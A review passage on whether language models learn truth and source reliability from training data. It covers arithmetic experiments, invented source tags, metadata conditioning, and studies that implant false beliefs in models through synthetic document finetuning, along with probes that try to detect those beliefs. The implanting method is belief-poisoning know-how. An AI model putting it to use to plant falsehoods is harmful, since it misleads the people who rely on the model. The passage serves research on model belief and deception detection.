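| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

The first two columns of results come from the same models but give very different impressions. On the pairwise score, the smallest model seems to favour truth strongly, but its share is only 18.6%. At 86 million parameters, the pairwise score is 37 points above chance and the share is 9 points above chance.

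The low shares in the small models are not evidence that they prefer errors, because a model that can't do the mathematics also gives probability to wrong answers. In a calibration test, Krestnikov trained models on a corpus with no wrong answers, so the share should have been 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but 64% at 3.5 million. The result at 86 million is therefore the most reliable, and Krestnikov obtained almost the same figure when each problem appeared only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution.

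The preference for correct solutions also holds when most of the training solutions are wrong. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that copied the frequencies in its data would assign 20% of the probability to the correct solution. The model with 86 million parameters assigned it 36%, or 31% on problems where the correct and wrong solutions are equally long. The errors together still got most of the probability.

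### Errors that follow a rule

The preference disappears when all the errors follow one consistent rule. On problems where the correct and wrong solutions are equally long, the earlier range of 43.5% to 48.8% for these models narrows to 46.7% to 49.3%, which is close to no preference.

With one false rule, each problem has only one wrong answer, so pairwise comparisons are reliable. They show that the model follows the majority of its training data. When 50% of the training solutions were correct, the smallest model preferred the correct solution in 47% of pairs. This fell to 28% when 40% were correct and 10% when 20% were correct.

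The model did not favour correct answers even when the false rules were inconsistent with one another. In one condition, sums were always one too high and differences two too low, so subtraction no longer undid addition. The model preferred the correct answer in 49% of pairs. It seems to matter whether the model can predict an error, not whether the errors form a coherent system of mathematics.

In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov tested whether a false rule loses its advantage when the text also reports facts that contradict it. He added observations to some problems, so that the false rule would predict 40 items, for example, and the next line would report a count of 50. This did not restore a preference for correct solutions on problems without observations. Krestnikov's explanation is that a consistent rule is wrong in a consistent way, so the model can learn the discrepancy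 as one more rule. Giving each discrepancy its own improvised excuse did not help either, and the model preferred the correct solution in 48% of pairs.

Checks inside the problem worked better. When Krestnikov built the false rules into chains of tasks with a verification step, the smallest model preferred correct solutions in 71% of pairs and the largest in 60.5%. The revised paper did not measure the share for these tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

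### Does compression explain the preference?

The compression account predicts that a model's preference for truth should grow with the number of false rules in the training data. If two false rules are in use and nothing in a problem shows which one applies, a compressed record of the data needs one extra bit per problem to identify the rule. With ten rules, it needs log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

In the first version, it seemed to. The revised version measured the share in the same smallest models and found no growth.

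| Number of false rules | Pairs won by the correct answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 77.6% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 84.8% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 88.3% | 38.7% |

Mass splitting accounts for the rise in the middle column. With ten rules, the model divides the same total probability among ten wrong answers, so the correct answer beats each one more easily. The increase in bits is real, but it can come from spreading the probability of errors over more answers, without moving any of it to the correct answer.

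A second test made the false answers progressively harder to describe, at four levels labelled 1, 4, 16 and 64. At 86 million parameters, the shares were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, so they did not rise as predicted. Level 1 used a single false rule, so its share should have been about 50%, but it was higher at every model size and reached 63% in the smaller models. A consistent falsehood therefore doesn't always do as well as the truth, and this experiment doesn't show why.

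Krestnikov therefore withdraws the claim that the preference rises with the complexity of the false system. The revised paper also no longer treats the 67% from the nine-to-one mixture as evidence of a preference, and it describes compression as an interpretation of the contrast between random errors and a single rule, not something the experiments measured. Krestnikov also withdraws an apparent correlation between how well the text compressed and how many pairs the correct answer won. The correlation depended partly on the conditions with several rules, and among those it reversed when Krestnikov used the share, although there were only five data points.

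Another control varied whether a model could predict the errors but kept their form the same. In these multiplication problems, the false answer is the true product plus a number from a fixed list of ten. For 12 × 7, the true answer is 84, so adding 3 gives the false answer 87. In the random condition, the added number can't be predicted from the problem. In the learnable condition, a digit computed from the problem determines which number is added, so a model can learn to predict the false answer.

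When the selection depended on one digit, models partly learned it, and the share on the correct answer fell below 50%. When it depended on two or three digits, models with around 400 million parameters mostly failed to learn it, and the share returned to about 50%. Random errors gave shares of 55% to 57% at this size. These results fit the idea that models favour the truth less when errors are predictable. Krestnikov ran the one-digit version in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, compared with the original 86 million.

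The control doesn't show that the models prefer false answers. Even in the one-digit version, they assigned the correct answer about twice the probability they assigned the false answer selected by the table. The share may have fallen because the models were less sure of the correct answer, and the two conditions also used different problems. The evidence supports predictability over compression as the factor that matters, but it doesn't establish the mechanism.

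### Irregular and systematic falsehood

Other experiments also show that models can learn a correct rule from data full of irregular errors. In *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (2024), models learned arithmetic perfectly from worked examples in which 70% of the digits were randomly corrupted, and failed only at 90%. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks, which are not language models, on addition that wraps around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12. They replaced 80% of the training answers with random wrong ones. The networks memorised the wrong answers, which spoiled their output on new problems. But when the researchers kept only the strongest repeating pattern in each neuron's weights, the remaining network solved new problems almost perfectly, so it had learned the rule despite the errors.

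Mass splitting complicates measurement, but it can be useful in practice. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-2 on invented facts from 100 simulated experts. Each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, and their errors were independent. The model was right over 80% of the time when it always gave its most probable answer, but its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20% when the researchers sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities.

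The model usually ranked the truth first because it gave the truth roughly 20% of its probability and spread the rest widely, not because it had become more inclined towards truth in Krestnikov's sense. *Transcendence* (2024), a study of models trained on chess games, describes this effect as an implicit majority vote, which can produce better play than any player in the training data. Voting removes mistakes that differ from player to player but preserves those that most players share.

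Abreu and colleagues point out that people who lack expertise often share the same misconceptions. They found that a model can still do better than its sources if experts write mainly about what they know, because this makes correct answers more common on each subject. This higher frequency is what helps the model, so there is no protection when people who are wrong about a subject also write the most about it.

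The same limit applies to the co-occurrence account. If every false document gave Lyon as the capital of France and Osaka as the capital of Japan, a model could learn to separate the true documents from the false ones. But with equal numbers of each, nothing would mark either kind as true, just as in the arithmetic world. In Ravfogel and colleagues' model, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject. They acknowledge that real falsehoods, unlike theirs, are not spread evenly over all the alternatives.

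Both accounts therefore give some reason to expect a model to discount irregular falsehoods, such as slips, typos and miscopied dates, but little reason to expect it to discount a popular myth that many people repeat in the same form. Such myths are the harder test of truthfulness because many texts support the same wrong answer.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to models trained on the web, because most of the models here are tiny and their training text consists of formulaic facts and calculations. The size of the effect also varies with architecture. At around 415 million parameters, Krestnikov found a share of 57% with one architecture and an inconclusive 51% with another.

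Real text also makes the share hard to measure. Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs with random names of the same type, which allowed an average of 2,764 false versions per paragraph. Models trained only on the original paragraphs should have had shares near 100%, but theirs were between 1.7% and 5.6%, because thousands of individually unlikely names together outweighed the correct one. The share corrects the pairwise comparison in arithmetic but fails here, so the experiment can't show whether models discount random falsehoods in Wikipedia text. Replacing names consistently avoids the problem by leaving only one false version, and models of all four sizes then preferred the original paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

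## Finetuning with invented sources to see which ones a model learns to trust

The text in Krestnikov's experiments and in those of Ravfogel and colleagues did not indicate who had written it. In 2023, two groups finetuned language models on claims from invented sources, one more reliable than the other, and tested what the models did with new claims from each.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested whether a model internalises more claims from a reliable source than from an unreliable one. A model has internalised a claim if it treats the claim as true when answering related questions. For example, a model that internalised "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would tell a tourist who wants to see the tower to go to Rome. The paper first appeared in October 2023 and was presented at ICML in 2024.

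They call this effect implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and researchers usually produce it with a special algorithm. Here it is implicit because the model had only ordinary training in predicting text.

### One alias under each tag

The data covers 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each, such as when they were born and what they did. The researchers replaced every name in the questions with an alias, a random string such as "xyz". Separate documents, called definitions, link an alias to a name. Each definition begins with a tag of six random characters that stands for a source, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Because the tags are random, the model can't have learned anything about their reliability in pretraining.

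| Stage | Tag | Definition | What the questions in training reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reliable | xyz is Cleopatra | xyz was a queen |
| 1 | unreliable | abc is Socrates | abc lived in the UK |
| 2 | reliable | bgn is Darwin | nothing |
| 2 | unreliable | qwe is Curie | nothing |

In stage 1, the model can use the definition of xyz to predict answers. It learned in pretraining that Cleopatra was a queen, so connecting xyz with Cleopatra makes "Queen" easier to predict. The definition of abc is misleading, because all the answers about abc fit someone other than Socrates. A definition and the questions about its alias are always in separate documents, so the model has to connect them using information stored in its weights.

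Stage 1 included 1,000 people under each tag, and others who had questions but no definition. The model trained on five questions about each person and was tested on the sixth. After 20 passes through the data, it did better on the test questions when the alias had a reliable definition than when it had none. It did slightly worse with an unreliable definition than with none, so it had not learned to ignore these definitions completely.

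Stage 2 adds 320 new people under each tag, with definitions but no questions. The researchers then asked the model all six questions about each new alias and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the person named in the definition, regardless of the tag. The score therefore measures how far the model accepted each definition. In its answers, the model treated bgn as Darwin more often than it treated qwe as Curie.

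Nothing in stage 2 rewarded this difference. The training losses were almost identical for both kinds of definition, so the model learned to predict their text about equally well. The tag affected whether the model used a definition to answer questions, but not whether it memorised the definition.

### How large the effect is and what changes it

The main experiment used the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open base model. The researchers ran the experiment 20 times, each time with new aliases, new tags and a new division of people into groups. They graph the gap between the tags but don't give a number, and they describe the differences as "small but significant". The gap was larger when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, although it got fewer of these questions right overall.

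They also varied how consistent the tags were. In stage 1, a share α of the reliable tag's definitions were correct, and the same share of the unreliable tag's definitions were wrong. In the main experiment, α was 1. When α was 0.5, the tags carried no information and the model treated them alike. The difference in how it treated them grew as α increased. At 0.95, the model internalised the few wrong definitions under the reliable tag more than the few correct ones under the unreliable tag. The tag's record therefore had more influence than the training questions about the particular alias, which contradicted the wrong definitions and supported the correct ones.

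The effect also depends on the order of words in a definition. It appeared clearly when the name came last, as in "tag, alias, name" or "alias, tag, name". In the three orders that put the name before the alias, the model did very poorly on direct questions about names, and the effect disappeared. This matches the reversal curse, a known weakness in which a model that learns "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". In the remaining order, "alias, name, tag", the model predicts the name before it reaches the tag. The effect there was absent on direct questions and weak on the ordinary ones.

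Among Pythia models of different sizes, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. Size may matter partly because recognising a wrong definition requires knowledge of real people, such as where Socrates lived. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 7B, in the larger GPT-Neo models, and on a second dataset about books, films and other creative works. Results for T5-3B, which has a different architecture, were mixed, and the two-stage test on creative works showed no effect.

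Increasing the batch size, the number of documents a model processes before each update to its parameters, instead weakened the effect. It practically vanished when each update used the whole dataset. But larger batches also made the model worse at everything else, so the weakening may not be specific to sources.

The effect can occur without pretraining, so it doesn't require a concept of reliable sources learned from human writing. The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on aliases for the numbers 0 to 99, with questions about whether an alias's number appeared in a list. The effect was weak but statistically clear over 50 runs. They also found it in an image classifier, where a pattern of pixels served as the tag.

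### When an unfamiliar tag does better

In stage 2, the researchers also included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. If stage 1 had taught the model to trust the reliable tag and distrust the unreliable one, the new tag should have come somewhere between them. On the direct question about names, it came first:

new tag > reliable tag > unreliable tag

Krasheninnikov and colleagues are unsure how to explain this. When they trained a model on the data from both stages together, the reliable tag did better than the new one, so the anomaly depends on the two-stage procedure.

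It is hard to call the effect trust if a source with a perfect record does worse than a new one. The gap between the two familiar tags is still real, but the model may have learned mainly to discount the unreliable tag. Familiarity might also lower performance on this test. The stage 1 questions are about jobs, dates and places but never names, so the model may have learned to use definitions with familiar tags only for those kinds of question. It would not have learned this restriction for a new tag. This explanation is speculative, and testing it would require adding questions about names to stage 1.

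Another result also suggests that a single test is weak evidence of a general attitude. The researchers skipped stage 1 and replaced the tags with "is" and "is not", whose meanings the model had already learned in pretraining. The model internalised the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked for names, but not when asked about attributes such as the country where a person lived.

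### Why a tag could change learning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose two mechanisms, which could both be at work. One concerns gradients. The gradient of a document is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the penalty on that document fastest. Training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. If **g**<sub>D</sub> is the gradient of a definition and **g**<sub>Q</sub> is the gradient of a question and its answer, a step of size η on the definition changes the penalty on the answer by approximately

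−η **g**<sub>D</sub> · **g**<sub>Q</sub>

Suppose both gradients have length 1 and η is 0.1. Learning the definition lowers the penalty on the answer by 0.06 if the cosine of the angle between the gradients is 0.6, but by only 0.01 if the cosine is 0.1. A model could therefore learn two definitions equally well but benefit much more from one of them when answering questions.

The researchers measured these cosines after stage 1, before the model had seen any stage 2 definitions. The gradients of definitions and their questions were more closely aligned under the reliable tag, so stage 1 had already changed how the model would learn from the next documents. But by the formula above, closer alignment is almost the same thing as a definition helping more with the answers, so the measurement describes the effect more precisely but doesn't explain its cause.

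The researchers cite earlier work on stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training in small batches, as a possible explanation. This method tends to favour parameters for which the gradients of different batches agree, and the tendency weakens as batches get larger. The batch-size results fit this explanation, but the researchers don't consider them conclusive because performance fell generally.

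The other mechanism is selective retrieval. The model might store definitions in slightly different places depending on their tags. In stage 1, it would learn to draw on the place that holds reliable definitions, because these help with the answers. It would then store new definitions alongside older ones with the same tag, and draw more often on those with the reliable tag.

To test this, the researchers trained linear probes on the model's activations during a question about an alias, to predict which tag had introduced that alias. With the standard word order, the probes did no better than chance and could not detect whether the alias had a definition. When the alias came before the tag, the probes could predict the tag. But the effect appears with both word orders, so it doesn't seem to depend on a record of the tag that a probe can read. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that the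 model probably doesn't recall the tag during a question and then decide whether to rely on the definition. The model might still retrieve definitions only from where reliable ones are stored, but it is unclear why the probes would then fail to detect that an alias had no reliable definition.

In the later paper *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) finetuned Llama 3.2 1B on six similar sets of questions about aliases, one after another. A linear probe could tell aliases in the first set from those in the last with about 90% accuracy, including aliases not used to train the probe. After some extra finetuning, the model itself could report which of two training stages an alias came from with about 80% accuracy. Linear probes can therefore find information in a model's activations about how it learned an alias, which makes the earlier probes' failure more informative.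 However, this study used a different model and didn't include reliable and unreliable tags.

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) also gives evidence that earlier training can change how a model retrieves facts it learns later. Jang, Kim and Lee trained two copies of Pythia 410M on the capitals of fictional countries. One copy saw only statements such as "The capital of A is B", while the other also saw the same facts as questions, commands and other forms. Both then received identical training on 1,000 new capitals, written only as statements. Both copies completed these statements almost perfectly. On a list form that neither had seen, "- Capital of X:", the copy trained only on statements got 0% right and the other got 97.7%.

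Earlier practice helped even when it used wrong capitals, raising average accuracy on two new forms from 1.2% to 68.1%. Jang and colleagues also made the failing copy succeed on the list form 96.3% of the time by replacing its activation just before the answer with one from a successful prompt. The model had already stored the fact but did not retrieve it with the original prompt. Something similar could happen in the tag experiment, where the model memorised both kinds of definition equally well but used them differently. The data on capitals had no source tags, so it supports a similar mechanism there only by analogy.

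### Two news sources and sixty chatbots

The other founding experiment uses two sources that disagree about the same subjects. It comes from *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023), which studied whether a model can use facts in its training data about AI systems like itself. Such facts come from sources of uneven quality, so this experiment tested whether a model learns which source to follow.

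The researchers invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. For example, TechNews might report that a chatbot answers in German, while BusinessNews reports that it replies with antonyms. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included "demonstrations", which in this experiment were further descriptions without a named source, each matching one of the two outlets. TechNews's reliability *p* is the proportion of demonstrations that matched it, and BusinessNews's is 1 − *p*.

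The researchers finetuned the base version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and asked it to describe the other 20 chatbots. They repeated the finetuning five times at each level of reliability.

| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 2 points |
| 90% | 100% | 0 points |
| 75% | 92% | 6 points |
| 50% | 60% | 7 points |

At 75% reliability, the model agreed with TechNews in 92% of its answers, so it did more than reproduce the frequencies in its data. As with the simulated experts of Abreu and colleagues, this could happen if the model usually gives its most probable answer. At 50%, neither outlet was more reliable, and the model's 60% agreement with TechNews could be chance or a slight preference for the name.

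These figures look much stronger than the gap between the tags, but the test is easier. Each chatbot has two competing descriptions, and the model only has to repeat one of them. In the tag experiment, the model has to connect "bgn" with Darwin and then use facts about Darwin. When Berglund and colleagues tried a harder version, where the model had to act like the chatbot in the more reliable description, the early results were inconclusive.

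A model could also score highly without using reliability, because neither the demonstrations nor the test prompts name a source. It would only need to learn that descriptions without a source usually look like TechNews's. Because all the finetuning happened in one stage, the experiment can't show whether the model learned less from BusinessNews or learned equally from both and chose between them when answering.

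### Reliability as agreement

The closest parallel from another research team is *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024), in which newspapers also gained influence by agreeing with other documents. The researchers finetuned Llama 2 7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, and some began with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper. The newspapers belonged to two groups, and for some people the researchers added biographies that named no newspaper and supported one group's version or the other's. The test people had only one biography from each group, so the model could choose between the two versions only by using the newspapers' records of agreement with other biographies.

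When the supporting biographies were evenly split, the model favoured each group about half the time. As the balance tilted towards one group, the model more often gave a higher probability to that group's claims about the test people. It also learned a less obvious cue in another version, where every biography cited the same newspaper and only the volume number, above or below 1,000, indicated the biography's group.

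Li and colleagues also undid a preference from pretraining. Before they added any supporting biographies, the model preferred claims written in the style of a newspaper to claims in the style of a novel in 63.9% of comparisons. Equal support for the two styles erased this preference, and nine times as much support for the novel style reversed it. Li and colleagues suggest that models acquire such preferences in pretraining because newspapers agree with other texts more often than novels do, but they didn't test this by pretraining models on different data.

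In all three experiments, as in the arithmetic world, a reliable source is one that agrees with other documents in the training data. The questions in the tag experiment draw on real facts about Cleopatra and Darwin, but the researchers chose xyz to stand for Cleopatra. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could gain influence in the same way if they are widespread enough to seem well supported.

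*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) interprets these results as abduction, or inference to the best explanation. If TechNews is reliable, other documents should match its descriptions. They do, so TechNews is probably reliable, and its claims about other chatbots are probably right too. On this reading, the model works out a source's reliability from evidence spread across its training data, although no document states it.

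Such an inference needs little evidence. Suppose a source is right either 90% or 10% of the time, and both are equally likely at first. After three claims that turn out to be right, the probability that it is the good source is

0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.1³) ≈ 0.999

Stage 1 of the tag experiment provides 1,000 definitions under each tag, all correct for one tag and all wrong for the other. A model that competently inferred each tag's reliability should then reject nearly every new definition under the unreliable tag, and the gap should be large. The small gap suggests that the model makes this inference weakly or applies it inconsistently, if it makes it at all. Aligned gradients could also produce the gap without the model representing reliability as a hypothesis.

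Imran and colleagues offer abduction as an interpretation of the earlier findings but did not test it on sources. They tested whether a model that had learned only a description of a chatbot could recognise it from its behaviour. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, identified a German-speaking chatbot called Pangolin at least 84% of the time after seeing German replies, compared with 49% before. It failed to identify the other two chatbots in this test, and the smaller GPT-4o mini failed on all three. The interpretation relies on this ability, which was still inconsistent in GPT-4o, a much newer model than Pythia.

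The artificial sources are also far easier to tell apart than real ones, because in stage 1 of the main tag experiment a fixed string perfectly predicts whether a definition is correct. Web text usually has no such labels, and *The SMeL Test* adds that models often don't see several documents together during training, let alone several on the same subject. A model that learns from a perfect tag might miss a much noisier cue, and later experiments with realistic documents did not find that a source's credibility affected what models came to believe.

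## Training on realistic documents with credibility cues, warnings and web addresses

Real documents have looser cues than the tags and outlet names in the experiments with invented sources. A cue might be a researcher's institution, technical vocabulary or a warning at the top. Developers can also add a web address to every page in the training data. Researchers have tried all of these cues, mostly for purposes other than studying reliability.

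### How deeply a model believes an implanted claim

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied synthetic document finetuning, a method for implanting a false belief in a model. They started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which a false claim is true. A language model turned the description into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers then finetuned Llama 3.3 70B, a post-trained model, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They did this separately for each of 24 false claims, grouped by plausibility.

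| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the model's training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

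Slocum and colleagues count an implanted claim as a belief if it behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. One such claim is that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test generality, they ask the model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they tell the model that it was just finetuned on something false, or have a second model argue against the claim for four turns. To test internal representation, they fit a linear probe on ordinary true and false statements and apply it to the claim and the fact it replaces.

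Most claims did well on all of these tests, and the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. Egregious claims were less stable. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also reports that implausible claims are harder to implant.

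In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes specifically to detect the false claims, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes detected most of the false claims, but missed every one about events after the model's training data ends and three of the five about earlier events. A successful probe may be detecting a quirk of the documents, such as their frequent use of words for surprise, rather than the model's disbelief.

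Implanting a falsehood may also change how a model represents unrelated statements. In the blog post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a probe on Llama 3 8B gave obvious truths an average score of 0.90 and obvious falsehoods 0.02. Finetuning the model on documents supporting one of three false claims reduced the gap between these averages from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Finetuning on either of two datasets of ordinary conversation barely changed the gap, but finetuning on mathematical problems reduced it to 0.75, so the false content may not have caused the change. The test used only 40 statements, and the probe may still have ranked truths above falsehoods just as accurately as before.

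### Famous, fictional and missing institutions

Slocum and colleagues tested whether credible sources strengthen an implanted belief by having a language model make small edits to the finished documents. One version replaced the fictional people and institutions with well-known, credible ones, another used believable fictional ones, and a third removed all affiliations and other marks of credibility. All three versions implanted the claims about equally well.

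Replacing technical terms with lay language weakened belief on some tests. The drop was clearest when the model had to choose between two highly technical descriptions of the world, one true and one false. A model trained on technical documents might favour the false description because its wording is familiar. The rewriting also made many documents more generic, so Slocum and colleagues couldn't determine what caused the drop.

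The researchers started with a set of poor documents, which were vague, contradicted parts of the original description and contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Removing the contradictions or making the documents support the claim more directly raised belief in it substantially. Making the documents look more realistic had much less effect. Before finetuning, the Llama model rated the documents for most claims as highly synthetic, yet it adopted the claims after training on them.

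These edits compare credible institutions with unknown ones or with no institution at all. They don't include a source with a bad reputation, so they can't show whether a model would learn less from InfoWars than from a university.

### Warnings and pretending

A warning is a much stronger cue than an institution's name. Slocum and colleagues added a sentence to the top of every document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer warning also identified which parts were false. Both warnings reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. The model easily recognised that the documents were false when the researchers put them in a prompt and asked whether they were trustworthy. So the model could use a warning when reading a document, but the warning did little to limit what it learned from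 the same document in training.

The researchers also trained the model to pretend, using synthetic conversations instead of documents. Each conversation began with an instruction that contained the false description, labelled it as false and told the assistant to pretend it was true. When the researchers removed the instruction and asked about the claims, the model no longer believed any of them, even the plausible ones. A similar instruction at the top of ordinary documents prevented belief only in the egregious claims.

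Slocum and colleagues suggest that the conversations changed a part of the model that handles role-play and left its usual truthful character unchanged. This resembles the persona hypothesis, since the model would be attributing the claims to a character it plays. The instruction contains the whole false description, so a simpler explanation may be that the model can answer by copying from the prompt and has little need to store the claims. The longer warning also summarised the description but did not prevent belief. This counts against the copying explanation, although that warning appeared in documents rather than conversations. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by keeping the description in the conversations and removing the order to pretend.

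Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, studied the same failure, which Mayne and colleagues call Negation Neglect, in Qwen3-8B, using documents from their earlier work. In one set of documents, the singer Ed Sheeran wins the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and another set describes a dentist in Portland who doesn't exist. Emphatic statements before and after each document say that it is untrue. Models trained on annotated documents like these identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. With a module called Goggles, they did so about 91% of the time, even without annotations on the documents.

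Goggles is a set of small networks that add a correction to each document's gradient before it updates the model's parameters. To train Goggles, Penman finetunes a model on documents with these corrections applied, then compares its answers with those of a teacher. The teacher is the original model, prompted with a summary of the document and an explanation that the content is fictional. Penman adjusts Goggles to bring the finetuned model's answers closer to the teacher's, and repeats this with many documents. Once trained, Goggles works on new documents without a teacher.

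The table gives the share of answers that treated the planted claim as false. The last column gives the results after Penman trained Goggles to attribute the documents to a safety test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

| Subject of the documents | No annotation | Annotated as untrue | Goggles, fiction | Goggles, safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's gold medal | 22% | 22% | 94% | 99% |
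| Invented dentist | 30% | 0% | 76% | 90% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% | 89% | 93% |
| 50 other invented subjects | 7% | 12% | 94% | 98% |

The annotations were no better overall than leaving the documents unlabelled. The results with Goggles show that a model can learn a claim together with its status as fiction, but not that it can work out this status during training, because Penman decided which documents to send through the module. Penman tested Goggles only on an 8-billion-parameter model, and the module stops working if the learning rate is lower than the one used to train it. A more laborious method, in which the model also trains on the teacher's answers about each new set of documents, worked about as well on Sheeran and better on the dentist.

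Penman suggests that models may neglect annotations because they are short compared with the documents. Another reason is that learning the story about Sheeran as fiction rather than fact does not reduce the penalty in training, because a model can predict the next sentence about Sheeran's training equally well either way.

### Web addresses in pretraining

Web addresses help a model predict a document's text, and they are available for most web text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put a domain name such as en.wikipedia.org before each document for the first 90% of pretraining. The training loss was computed only on the document's tokens, so the model could use the address but didn't have to predict it. For the last 10%, they left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them.

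Gao and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of documents that included their web addresses. It averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training without addresses. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so adding addresses achieved the same average with a third less data. Each condition was run only once. Adding addresses also raised the TruthfulQA score from 35.2% to 38.5%, but ordinary training on 240 billion tokens reached 37.8%, so addresses may not have any special effect on truthfulness.

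The savings don't depend on recognising the sources. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, the average score was still 56.7%. The model apparently benefited because the strings marked which documents belonged together. It may have learned from the text of each group which groups were most useful, or organised what it learned more effectively without learning about quality. Gao and colleagues propose both explanations, but their experiments don't distinguish between them.

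Adding a web address to the prompt also changed the model's accuracy. On a test of common sense, it scored 54.7% without an address, 60.9% with the address of the trivia site FactMonster, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, an anonymous message board. The difference may reflect sensitivity to reliability, but it may also arise because trivia sites are more likely to contain text that resembles the test questions. An invented address, factquizmaster.com, also helped, although it had no record of accuracy.

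*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared full web addresses with other labels for training documents, using models with 1.5 billion parameters. Models trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens performed as well as models trained without labels on 100 billion. Neither scores for a page's educational quality nor labels for its topic and format reduced the number of tokens needed. Addresses improved results when test prompts included five worked examples, but made almost no difference without examples. The researchers couldn't reproduce the gains from Gao and colleagues' schedule, possibly because the two studies used different data and tests.

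Addresses surprisingly worked better than quality scores, even though a score seems a more direct guide to which pages deserve attention. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that the original three-level scores were too coarse. Scores at least ten times finer saved as much data as addresses did. The paper concludes that labels have to be detailed to help. Detail can't be the whole explanation, because the unsuccessful topic and format labels had 576 possible combinations, many more than the number of levels in the finer scores. Another advantage of full addresses is that the end often summarises the page. An ending such as "/wiki/Metadata" makes the coming text easier to predict without indicating whether it is accurate.

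Large models are now trained with similar labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model with 11 billion active parameters, describes adding each document's type, language, domain and source to the pretraining text.

These results show that information about a document's origin helps a model learn to predict text. They don't show that the model learns which sources are reliable, since a model can use sources for prediction without preferring the accurate ones. To test that, an experimenter would need to ask questions on which groups of sites disagree, leave out the addresses, and check whether the model's answers match those of the sites that are more accurate on other subjects.

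### When source labels make a model worse

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* that labels in the training data can make a model worse at completing short prompts. They trained small transformers on an artificial language with 32 grammars. A program generated each sequence by choosing between two sets of rules five times, and these choices together determined the grammar. In half of the training sequences, labels revealed some or all of the choices. The researchers then gave each model the start of an unlabelled sequence and checked whether it could complete the sequence grammatically.

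| Choices revealed in training | 5 symbols in prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

To predict the next symbol without a label, a model has to weight each grammar's prediction by how likely that grammar is given the prompt, just as it would weight personas under the truthful persona hypothesis. Training with labels that reveal the grammar teaches the model to apply each grammar, but not to work out which one produced the text. The model can therefore benefit from having learned each grammar well when a long prompt makes the grammar easy to identify, but it is worse at guessing the grammar from a short prompt. In support of this explanation, probes on the activations of models trained with three or five labels could identify the grammar after five symbols only about as often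 as chance.

People often ask language models one-line questions. If real models behave like these small ones, adding addresses in pretraining could make it harder for a model to infer from a short question's wording that a careful author would answer it. There is little sign of this harm so far. In the experiments by Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, addresses didn't help with short prompts but didn't lower the average score either.

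### Why the invented sources had more influence

The results on institutions and warnings don't necessarily conflict with the experiments on invented sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues needed 20 runs to establish a small gap between their reliable and unreliable tags. Slocum and colleagues report no strong effect of credibility, but their comparison could easily have missed an effect that small.

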